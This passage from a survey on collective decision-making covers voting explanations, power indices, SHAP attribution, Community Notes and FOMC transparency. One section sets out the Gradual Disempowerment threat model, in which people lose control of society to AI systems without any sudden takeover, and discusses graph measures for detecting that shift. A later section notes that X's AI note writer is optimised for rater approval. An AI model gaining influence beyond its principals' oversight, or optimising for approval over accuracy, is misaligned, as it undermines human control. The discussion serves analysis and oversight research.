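| Residual | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| System 2: budget | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
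| Paid for the bridge | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Residual | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

System 1 is odd because Ben, who would have been happy with either project, pays twice as much for the bridge as Carla, who wanted only the bridge. Ben could also withdraw his 2/3, add it to Ada's 2/3 and buy the clinic instead, with money left over. Boehmer and colleagues forbid price systems that allow such a swap, a condition they call 1-stability. System 2 meets it because Ada and Ben would have exactly one unit between them, which fits the two projects' equal support.

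The main method, Continuous Phragmén, produces System 2. Every voter earns money at the same steady rate and spends it immediately on selected options they approve, starting with those that their supporters can pay off soonest. Voters with nothing to buy save their money. The method stops a voter from saving or paying more when that would break 1-stability. Once every selected option is paid for, it tops up the smallest budgets as far as 1-stability allows.

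Now suppose Dev votes too and approves only the clinic, but the town still picks the bridge. The clinic has three supporters and the bridge has two. Ada, Ben and Dev reach the limit when each has earned 1/3, because together they could then buy the clinic. Carla has to pay the remaining 2/3 of the bridge's price, and Ben's budget later rises to 2/3. Ada and Dev end with budgets of 1/3, half as large as Ben's and Carla's, so the explanation shows that the result favoured Carla's side.

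Some reasonable demands on these explanations conflict. Monotonicity requires that when a voter stops approving a selected option, their budget does not rise relative to anyone else's. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no method can combine this with 1-stability and two mild conditions on budgets. In their example, three voters approve one winner, two others approve a second winner, and all five have equal budgets. One of the second winner's supporters then withdraws approval, so the other has to pay that winner's whole price. Each of the first three voters shares a rejected favourite with that payer, so 1-stability requires all three to spend their full budgets. Those budgets therefore add up to 1, the price of one winner, and at least one of them is 1/3 or less. The voter who withdrew must still get at least the average budget of 2/5, which violates monotonicity because their budget has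 risen relative to that of a voter with 1/3 or less. A larger budget therefore doesn't always mean that a voter got more of what they wanted, since the voter who withdrew no longer approves any winner.

Budgets were still useful warning signs in experiments. The researchers generated 1,000 artificial elections with between 10 and 100 voters and picked the winners at random. Whenever the result failed a strong test of proportional representation, Continuous Phragmén gave some voters less than the average budget. In another test, the researchers secretly gave some voters more weight, chose winners with a proportional rule and checked whether the budgets revealed the weights. The correlation between budgets and weights, where 1 is a perfect match, was above 0.7 in 65.3% of elections. A simpler method, which splits the price of each winner equally among its supporters, passed 0.7 in 72.8% of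 elections, although it violates two of the principles that Continuous Phragmén was built to satisfy. Those principles may make an explanation more sensible without making it better at detecting unequal influence.

Boehmer and colleagues found broadly similar results with real votes on city budgets. They also audited an automatic summary of a discussion on Polis, the website that collected statements for Collective Constitutional AI, and found that it didn't represent the topics in proportion. Such audits work even when nobody knows how the selection was made. For the same reason, the budgets in an audit can show that a result looks as if someone had extra power, but can't prove that anyone did. These budgets also describe one finished vote, whereas power indices measure how often a voter could be decisive across many possible votes. The computation needed for Continuous Phragmén can grow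 with the cube of the number of voters, so auditing a national vote might require a faster version.

### Do explanations make people accept the result?

*Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction* (Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus, 2022) tested explanations on 465 people. Each participant played one of 29 voters choosing the best of three breakfast cereals from a distant country. The researchers assigned each participant a ranking of the cereals and paid a bonus that depended on how high it ranked the winner. The winner was never the participant's first choice. Participants saw all the votes but not the voting rule, and rated their satisfaction and acceptance from 1 to 5.

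Some participants also saw a list of reasons for the result, written either by other people or by a program that used six statistics, such as first-place votes, last-place votes and Borda scores. The lists raised both satisfaction and acceptance, especially among people who had ranked the winner last. The program's lists worked as well as the human ones on both measures, and did more to reduce the share of participants who thought another cereal should have won.

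This is encouraging for anyone who has to announce an unpopular result, but also a little worrying, because the program leaves out any statistic on which the winner trails a rival. In two of the four sets of votes, the researchers tried two different winners. The program could offer five reasons for one and one for the other, and neither list would mention the case against that winner. Such an explanation can make people more willing to accept a result without helping them judge whether it was right.

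The stakes were also low, and people may be harder to console when a vote decides something important, such as the fate of a hospital rather than the choice of a cereal. Contet and colleagues point out that such statistics carry no logical guarantee that they establish the winner. Minimal supports do, but they have not yet been tested on voters by Contet and colleagues. A useful experiment would show people minimal supports for correct results alongside persuasive lists for incorrect ones, and measure whether they could tell the difference.

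### Rules that neural networks learn

So far, someone has always written down the voting rule. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024), Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained neural networks to imitate three known rules: Borda, Copeland and plurality, which counts only first choices. They tried three network designs and four ways of generating ballots, and checked whether the networks picked the right winners and respected the axioms behind the rules.

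A network could imitate a voting rule's results and still violate the principles that the rule guarantees, so the networks were not, in the researchers' phrase, "correct for the right reasons". Networks shown examples of the principles did not learn them either. But when the principles guided the training, the networks could form new voting rules.

An auditor can read very little of such a rule. If a network imitates Borda, the Borda formula describes most of its choices but not its mistakes. If the rule is new, the auditor knows which principles the developers aimed for, but there may be no formula. The methods described above help only to a limited extent. A chain of axioms proves who should win only if the rule obeys those axioms in every election. Minimal supports make sense for a network, since the idea comes from research on explaining AI models, but finding the smallest one for an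 unrestricted model is probably even harder than the NP-complete case.

Testing a network on sample elections can prove that it violates an axiom, but not that it never will. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes this problem in auctions run by neural networks. Developers want bidders to have no reason to lie, so during training a program searches for profitable lies and penalises the network for them. If the search is weak, it can miss profitable lies that a stronger search would find. Some principles are safer to build into the network's design. For example, a designer can ensure that the order of the ballots never affects the result. Researchers have also proved limits on how much bidders can gain by lying in some trained auctions, but only in restricted settings.

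In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at DeepMind trained an AI system to design a redistribution scheme that most players of an investment game would vote for. The players, who played for real money, started with unequal wealth and could pay into a common fund, and the scheme decided how to share the proceeds. The AI's scheme won a majority vote against schemes designed by human players and several standard ones.

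The researchers say in plain terms that the winning scheme made up for some of the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little. Few learned rules can be described this simply, and players can argue about whether those aims are fair. But the description only summarises what the scheme tends to do, so a player couldn't use it to work out their own payment or prove that a particular payment was correct. The vote doesn't show that players understood the scheme either, since they can prefer it for what it pays them without knowing how it works. Training a scheme to win a majority vote also doesn't reward treating the minority well, unless enough of the majority care about them.

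## Can we measure who influenced a collective decision?

A participant can have a vote that never changes the result. Political scientists check for this with power indices, which measure how often each voter could decide the result across all possible combinations of votes.

### A country whose vote never counted

In 1958 the six members of the European Economic Community, a forerunner of the European Union, made some decisions by weighted vote in a Council of Ministers. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

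Luxembourg had 6% of the votes, but it could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes. Every other country had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11 and Luxembourg had no power.

The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures each voter's influence on a collective decision. If voters join the "yes" side one at a time in a random order, the voter who brings the total up to the threshold for passing is pivotal. A voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal.

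Since Luxembourg is never pivotal, we can leave it out and consider the 120 orders of the other five countries. Belgium is pivotal when the Netherlands and exactly two large countries have already joined, giving the "yes" side 10 votes. There are three pairs of large countries, and for each pair the three earlier countries can arrive in six orders. Belgium is therefore pivotal in 18 of the 120 orders, or 9/60. The Netherlands' share is also 9/60. The three large countries split the remaining 42/60 equally, so each gets 14/60.

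The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions in which a voter is critical, regardless of the order in which voters join. A voter is critical if the coalition wins with them and loses without them. *Voting in the European Union* counts 14 winning coalitions out of 64. Each large country is critical in 10 of them, each middle-sized country in 6 and Luxembourg in none. Dividing each country's count by the total for all countries, 42, gives its index.

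| Country | Votes | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 14/60 = 23.3% | 10/42 = 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 9/60 = 15.0% | 6/42 = 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |

According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025), the Banzhaf index measures a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide, such as a budget. The two indices usually give similar results, although the paper reports a rare case in which they ranked countries differently.

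A country's power depends on other countries' votes as well as its own. Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy (2018), in *Brexit*, calculated that if France had left the 1958 council and the threshold had fallen to 9, Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index would have risen from 0 to 13.3%. Belgium and the Netherlands would have had the same index, although each had twice as many votes as Luxembourg.

Small details of the rule matter too. Under the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, 12 votes were enough only when the treaty required a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive. In other weighted votes, at least four countries also had to agree, so France, Germany and Italy needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Under that version of the rule, Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/60 rather than zero.

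### From voters to a model's inputs

The Shapley–Shubik index is a special case of the Shapley value, which Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. If *v*(*S*) is what a set of members *S* can achieve and the group has *n* members, then member *i*'s value is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum covers every set *S* that excludes *i*. The first bracket is the chance that exactly the members of *S* come before *i* in a random order, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*. For a vote, *v*(*S*) is 1 if *S* can pass a proposal and 0 if it can't.

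*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies the same formula to AI models in a method called SHAP. The model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's age and income, take the place of the members. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* keep their actual values and the others vary. The SHAP values divide up the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other division of this kind meets a short list of conditions. Two of these are that the contributions add up to this gap and that an input never loses credit when a change to the model makes that input contribute more.

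The formula and its guarantees carry over from votes to models, but *v* is much harder to justify for a model. The 1958 treaty specified which countries could pass a proposal together, whereas an analyst has to choose what it means for a loan applicant's age to be "absent", and the scores depend on that choice.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that SHAP scores can be badly misleading, using a model with two yes-or-no inputs. If the first input is "yes", the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". When both are "yes", changing only the first input would change the output, while changing only the second would not. Yet SHAP gives the first input a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25.

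The first input has a SHAP score of 0 because two effects cancel out. The model's average output is 0.75. Fixing the first input alone raises the average to 1, but fixing it after the second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. SHAP correctly measures how each input changes the average output, which is not what most people mean by importance.

Létoffé and colleagues fix this by setting *v*(*S*) to 1 if the inputs in *S* guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise, which gives the first input all the credit. The same test defines a minimal support, and using it turns the calculation back into one about voting power. They compared the two methods' rankings of the most important inputs on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits, so the choice of *v* can completely change which inputs rank as most important.

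### What power indices leave out

The formula takes much longer to calculate as the number of participants grows, because *n* participants form 2ⁿ sets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs, which form about a million sets. The European Union's 27 members form 134 million. Faster methods exist for weighted votes, and sampling random orders of participants gives good estimates, so computing time is a bigger obstacle for complicated AI models than for elections.

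When everyone has one vote, each of *n* voters has an index of 1/*n*, which is a poor measure of real influence. If 1,001 people vote by tossing coins, each has about a 2.5% chance of deciding the result. If each person has a 60% chance of voting "yes", that chance falls to less than one in a billion.

Standard indices also ignore political ties, which make some coalitions much more likely than others. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) studies an online system in which members of Germany's Pirate Party could delegate their votes. It therefore considers measures based on real voting history alongside the indices. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) points out that power also depends on the voting rule when there are three or more options. The standard indices don't capture this either.

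The most serious omission is persuasion before the vote. Each of the five members of the town committee has an index of 1/5, even if Ada's speech changed two votes. The Shapley formula could in principle credit her speech. Let *v*(*S*) be the number of votes for the bridge when only the members of *S* speak. If only Ada's report about the flood risk changes votes, *v* is 4 when she speaks and 2 when she doesn't, so her value is 2 and everyone else's is 0.

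Calculating each member's influence without assuming the answer would require running a five-member meeting 32 times, once for each possible set of speakers, with members who had forgotten the earlier meetings. Researchers can reset AI agents this way, so they can calculate influence scores for them. Even then, the formula needs adjusting if members defer to whoever speaks first, because the result depends on the speaking order as well as on who speaks.

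One adjustment is to count only the orders that fit a known causal graph, which is a map of what can affect what. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) proves that this can also make the calculation much faster for some models. But for a committee, the causal graph is much of what we want to find out. *The Spread of Voting Attitudes in Social Networks* (2018) instead assumes that people copy the neighbour with the highest Shapley–Shubik index. This shows how attitudes would spread under that assumption, but it does not show whether people behave that way.

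### Gradual disempowerment

One of the main worries about advanced AI rests on the difference between having a vote and having influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without a sudden takeover, even while still holding elections.

Their argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order.

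If AI takes over this work, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens. Competition would push companies and governments to hand over more decisions, even if no AI system sought power. Loss of control in one area would then spread to others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby governments and shape public opinion. Eventually people might be unable to regain control or even to secure basic necessities.

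Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on these systems to keep each other in check moves the problem instead of solving it. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for that income and have less leverage over it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse. People have organised against technologies, fought over them and changed their course. They also react to what they expect, so fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives. Jedlička regards neglecting conflict and collective action as a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts.

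This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly or by default, but a weaker reason to think that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and expect competition to wear it down and automated security forces to make protest less effective. AI might also remove leverage that past movements had, such as strikes, which work because employers need the strikers.

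It's also uncertain how much institutions depend on needing people's work. Retired people do little paid work and still have a lot of political influence in many democracies. But they live in societies run by other people, many of whom expect to retire one day, so we may not be able to infer much from their position about a society that needs almost nobody's work.

Better measurements could help settle some of this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of laws, though they acknowledge that there is often no outside standard to compare these with. A power index would not help, because every citizen's index would stay the same even if AI systems wrote all the laws and chose what voters read about them.

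### Influence graphs

Equilibria Network, Jonas Hallgren's research group, wants to detect such a shift by representing markets, social networks and democracies as graphs. Each participant is a point, and the line between two participants is weighted by how strongly they influence each other. Prices, beliefs or political preferences travel along the lines. Using the same measures for every system could reveal influence moving between them, such as from markets into politics, which separate studies might miss.

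In the simplest model, everyone's view moves towards the views of those they are linked to. If *xᵢ* is participant *i*'s view and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the link between *i* and *j*, then

rate of change of *xᵢ* = Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ* (*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*)

The Laplacian is the matrix *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* lists the weight of every link and *D* lists each participant's total weight along its diagonal. The rates of change are then −*Lx*.

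The spectral gap, λ₂, is the second-smallest eigenvalue of *L*. It is the rate at which the most persistent disagreement fades, so a small gap means that some part of the network is slow to agree with the rest. It equals the smallest possible value of

Σ *wᵢⱼ* (*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)² / Σ *xᵢ*²

where the top sum counts each link once, and the views add up to zero without all being zero. The pattern of views that gives this smallest value is the Fiedler vector. Its positive and negative entries split the participants into two groups, usually where the links between them are weakest.

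Equilibria Network proposes three signs that influence is passing from people to AI systems:

- AI systems increasingly occupy the positions that connect otherwise separate parts of the graph. The measure is betweenness, which counts how often a participant lies on the shortest path between two others.
- AI systems reach agreement among themselves faster than people do. The measure is the spectral gap of the AI part of the graph divided by that of the human part.
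- The Fiedler vector puts people on one side and AI systems on the other.

The group considers the absence of these signs necessary but not sufficient for human control, because a graph does not show whether the messages passing through it are manipulative.

### Recomputing the eight-trader market

The group's worked example is a market with four human traders and four AI traders. Links between traders of the same type have a weight of 1, and two links between humans and AIs have a weight of 0.1. The group gives the spectral gap as 0.19, which is too high.

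We can check this by giving each human the value +1 and each AI the value −1. Only the two links between the groups connect different values, so the top of the fraction is 2 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.8 and the bottom is 8. The spectral gap can therefore be at most 0.1. If each group is fully connected and the links between groups join separate pairs, the gap is about 0.098. The published figure would fit if those links had a weight of 0.2.

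The error affects the calculated time for the market to settle, since a disagreement shrinks to about a third of its size in a time of 1/λ. In the published example, this takes 0.5 time units within each group and about 5 between the groups, a ratio of 10. The correct time between the groups is about 10. If the traders in each group form a ring, which would fit the other published eigenvalues, the time within groups is still 0.5 and the ratio is about 20. If each group is fully connected, the time within groups is 0.25 and the ratio is about 40.

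So the correction deepens the divide between people and AI systems, and the Fiedler vector still identifies it. The larger problem is the group's conclusion from the example that AI traders who agree quickly among themselves will settle on prices that people then drift towards. This doesn't follow from the model if influence works equally in both directions, because every link then raises one trader's price by as much as it lowers the other's, and the average never changes. If the humans start at $10 and the AIs at $20, everyone ends at $15, however quickly the AIs agree. Speed would matter only if the market had to settle on a price before the humans and AIs converged.

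Now suppose the cross-links run in only one direction, so that two humans watch AI prices but no AI watches human prices. Everyone then ends at $20, and people have no influence on the final price. If an analyst draws the links without directions, all three signs give the same readings as before, so the analyst cannot use them to tell a market where people have half the influence from one where people have none.

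### Finding out who influences whom

Adding directions to the graph requires measuring who influences whom. Influence usually can't be observed directly, so researchers often infer it from correlations. But two traders who read the same news will trade similarly without influencing each other, and AI agents built on the same model may act alike without communicating. Position in a graph can also mislead, because a participant who connects two communities might shape everything that passes between them or simply forward it.

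Network scientists have used related methods to recover party blocs from voting records in the US Congress, which is some evidence that these methods find real divisions. However, finding blocs is a different task from finding out who influenced whom. Equilibria Network has not yet tested its three signs on a case where one group is known to have lost influence. One such test could use records of trade between countries before and after sanctions, and check whether the signs changed at the right time and in the right direction.

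Simulations would be another useful test, because the researcher sets the true influence and can check whether the measures recover it. In *CI Lab*, Hallgren (2026) describes software for this kind of work and a study that compares direct, representative and delegated voting under attack, but gives no numerical results.

An experiment could measure influence without a graph. Suppose a city council takes advice from an AI model on hundreds of small planning decisions. For each decision, officials could randomly choose which of two models gives advice and whether councillors see a summary of residents' comments. If the choice of model often changed the decision and the residents' comments rarely did, the council would have good evidence that its AI advisers had more influence than the public. The result would apply only to that council and that kind of decision, and councillors who knew about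 the experiment might consider the comments more carefully than usual.

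## Does openness still work when very many people take part?

Measuring influence requires records that most collective decision systems keep private. Community Notes on X is an exception. Volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. X publishes the algorithm's code, the notes and each rating, with pseudonyms in place of raters' names. More than a million people have rated notes, so the system is a good test of how much openness helps at that scale.

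### How the algorithm picks a note

Raters mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A simple average would let the larger political camp decide. The algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Birdwatch*, named after an early version of the system, instead predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

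Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and *iᵤ* is the rater's leniency. The factors *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are the rater's and the note's positions on a spectrum of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's term, *iₙ*, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't account for.

The algorithm's input does not include anyone's politics. It searches for the numbers that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large numbers, and people who rate the same notes alike end up close together on the line. X shows a note if the note's own term meets the standard threshold, which has been 0.40.

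Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of 1 (right) and 20 have a viewpoint of −1 (left). Let μ be 0.25, and let all raters be equally lenient, so that *iᵤ* is 0. If we ignore the penalty, two notes might score as follows.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Right raters who call it helpful | 90% | 70% |
| Left raters who call it helpful | 10% | 70% |
| All raters who call it helpful | 74% | 70% |
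| Note's viewpoint factor | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note's own term | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.9 on the right and 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.1 on the left. The viewpoint factor explains most of the note's popularity, so the note's own term stays low. Only the bridging note appears, although more people liked the partisan one.

The full system also rejects notes whose viewpoint factor is 0.5 or more in either direction, filters out some raters, and runs additional versions of the model for particular topics and groups of users.

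### Can outsiders reproduce the results?

Researchers can come close to reproducing X's decisions about which notes to publish. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million public ratings in about three hours on one graphics processor. In an earlier fit to a smaller set, their estimates of each note's own term separated the notes X had published from those it had rejected with an AUROC of 0.993. The AUROC fell to 0.880 when they compared published notes with all others, including those still waiting for a verdict.

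Open code is much less useful without data. X has also released about 615,000 lines of the code that chooses which posts appear in users' feeds. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced that code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where it depends on a model, service, list or setting that X did not release. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders can read this code and still not be able to predict which post comes first. They also can't normally confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. With Community Notes, they can at least compare their own results with X's decisions.

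That check is possible only while X keeps publishing the data. The release of 14 June 2026 contained the 212.9 million ratings that Andreou and Sirivianos used. A release three weeks later had only 55.7 million usable ratings, and X keeps only the newest release online, so nobody can repeat the full analysis from the current public data.

### What does the viewpoint factor mean?

The algorithm finds a line of disagreement but doesn't identify what the disagreement is about. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared this line with separate measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it lines up with the left-right divide.

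One line may not be enough to describe people's viewpoints. When Andreou and Sirivianos gave each rater and note a second viewpoint number, the error in predicting held-back ratings fell by 6%. They interpret the second number as trust in institutions, partly because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme values, but they didn't measure anyone's trust directly. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of the fifth that were least divisive on this second line and 11.7% of the most divisive fifth. Adding a second line wouldn't by itself get these notes published, because their own terms were low in both versions. X would have to decide whether a note that bridges one divide but not the other should be published.

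A deeper problem is that we can't tell from the ratings which viewpoint is neutral. In the example, zero was midway between the two camps. If we instead treat the average rater, at 0.6, as neutral, the right raters' viewpoint becomes 0.4 and the left raters' becomes −1.6. If we also raise the partisan note's own term by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, to 0.49, every predicted rating stays the same, but the partisan note now passes the threshold.

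*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a shift can reverse the order of any two notes with different leanings. More ratings don't help, because both versions fit them equally well. The penalty on large numbers determines which version the algorithm picks. Under simplified conditions, the algorithm's neutral point falls between the true neutral viewpoint and the average rater's, so if the raters lean right, notes that lean right get a boost.

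The researchers confirmed this in simulations but have not tested it on real Community Notes data, where nobody knows the true neutral point. X could set the neutral point using outside information, such as notes that experts have graded, although that would make the experts' viewpoint the neutral one. X could also require high approval from each side. The partisan note, with 10% approval on the left, would fail that test wherever the neutral point was.

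### Why did a particular note fail?

In June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had received 21,870, but a news feed had updated his total a minute after the others. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one of the notes debunked it, but X showed none of them.

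The public data rules out a shortage of ratings as an explanation, because a public dashboard classed nearly all the notes as deadlocked. DiResta suggests that people with a political motive to believe the rumour could in effect veto the correction. That is plausible, but the ratings alone can't show whether these people believed the rumour, disliked the wording or thought a note unnecessary. The reasons that raters tick help a little. In Purnell (2026), *AI Writers on Community Notes*, raters ticked "note not needed" as a reason in 42.4% of the "not helpful" ratings on notes by people.

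An outsider could go further by removing one set of ratings, refitting the model and checking whether the note passes. This would apply patching to a crowd, and it could identify the ratings that blocked a note. It would not explain why people gave those ratings, because the records show how the result was calculated but leave out much of the raters' reasoning.

### Accuracy, delay and coordinated rating

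The notes that do appear seem to be mostly accurate and useful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) was written by people who work on the system for its owner, but the evidence it cites comes from other researchers. Allen and colleagues judged 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once it had a note, and Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut the spread of such posts by 62% on average. The accuracy figure covers one subject, so it may not hold for breaking news.

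Most notes are never published. Andreou and Sirivianos put the published share at 10.85%, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that it is about 10% and declining. The paper also finds that contributors write more after X publishes one of their notes, so a low rate may discourage the volunteers the system needs. Among notes that got a verdict, the median wait in Purnell's data was about six hours, and a tenth waited nearly two days or longer. A viral post may have reached most of its audience by then.

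Some people also try to rig the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful" after X had published it. The note lost its published status after about a day, though this doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared.

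Publishing the Community Notes algorithm helps both attackers and defenders. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the algorithm treats new raters as neutral until it has enough of their ratings to place them. Approval counts most when it comes from raters who appear neutral. Anyone planning to open many accounts can learn this from the published model, but the researchers also used the model to design a repair, which estimates how reliable each rater is. If the model were secret, an attacker could probably still discover the weakness by trial and error, while outside researchers would struggle to fix it.

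### AI writers

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed this arrangement in 2025, with people doing all the rating. By June 2026, an AI writer run by X's team was producing 52% of the notes shown. Miller and colleagues report that the total number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in roughly the first year of AI writing.

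Purnell found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of notes by people between September 2025 and March 2026. That comparison favors the AI writers, because they work from posts that users have already flagged, and X restricts writers whose notes do badly. Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes by people on the same posts. At first sight the AI did worse, since X showed 13% of its notes and 18% of the notes by people.

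But the AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for notes by people. The algorithm penalises large numbers, which pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the others 0.18. Raters on the left, centre and right all tended to prefer the AI notes, by the smallest margin on the right.

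X's AI note writer drafts several notes and uses models trained on past Community Notes data to pick the ones raters are likely to approve. This works well when raters reward accuracy, but it could also train the writer to match whatever raters regard as neutral. X has published the writer's software, but the code doesn't explain why a language model chose a particular claim.

Human raters are still a check on errors. Another X tool uses AI to draft notes for people to edit. During the Los Angeles rumour, it produced notes that wrongly supported the claim, because the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed. The notes never got enough approval from raters to appear.

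### When the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Openness can also change how people decide. Community Notes raters use pseudonyms, but the system still tracks how well their ratings match the outcome and discounts some raters on that basis. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an argument that this kind of moderation pushes minority raters towards the majority view. More direct evidence comes from a much smaller group, whose members speak under their own names.

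The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its staff taped the meetings to prepare minutes, and members generally believed that no word-for-word record survived. In 1993 the public learned that transcripts existed, and the committee agreed to release them after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares what members said before and after they knew that the public would one day read it.

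A before-and-after comparison could pick up other changes, such as a shift in the economy. The researchers therefore checked whether newer members changed more than experienced ones, since newcomers still have more of their reputation to build. They counted features such as questions and references to numbers. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together, to measure which subjects each member raised.

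The researchers found that when the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more subjects and used more numbers, which suggests that they prepared better. The researchers call this discipline. When the discussion turned to interest rates, newer members showed conformity by speaking up less often and keeping closer to the subjects that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, talked about.

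To compare the two, the researchers measured how often other members later took up the subjects a person had raised. By this measure, newer members became more influential, and the researchers concluded that discipline probably outweighed conformity. That conclusion is reasonable, but the study did not show that newer members' greater influence on discussion led the committee to set better interest rates. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nothing else around 1993 affected newcomers differently.

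### When watching people makes them decide worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), by the economist Andrea Prat, explains how conformity can arise. It distinguishes between observing an expert's actions and observing their results.

Suppose a fund manager chooses between shares and bonds each year, and shares do better in 70% of years. Half of all managers are skilled, and their analysis is always right. The other half's analysis is no better than a coin toss. No manager knows which kind they are. If the analysis favours bonds, the manager should buy bonds, which will then do better 56% of the time.

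But skilled managers favour bonds in only 30% of years, while unskilled ones favour them in 50%. Investors who see a manager buy bonds, and don't yet know the result, should lower their estimate of the chance that the manager is skilled from 50% to 37.5%. If the manager buys shares instead, they should raise it from 50% to 58%. A manager who cares about this impression has a reason to buy shares even when the analysis favours bonds. If every manager does this, investors lose money in some years and can't tell who is skilled.

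If investors see only whether the manager's choice paid off, the best way to look skilled is to be right, so the manager follows the analysis. Letting people watch the choice does little harm if they can also judge the result soon afterwards. Watching is most dangerous when results come late or are hard to interpret, as they often are for interest rates and public policy.

### Secret ballots, and what to publish

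If voters in a public election can prove how they voted, an employer can punish them or a party can pay them for their vote. Secrecy discourages bribes because the buyer can't check how the person voted. It has to be compulsory, since otherwise the buyer could demand proof. Pseudonyms offer weaker protection. For example, a Community Notes rater may be able to let someone else look up their ratings by revealing their pseudonym.

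Secrecy is harder to justify for people who decide on others' behalf than for private citizens, who don't have to account to anyone for their votes. Voters can't hold a member of parliament to account without knowing how that member voted, so the votes should be public even if publicity encourages some members to follow their party.

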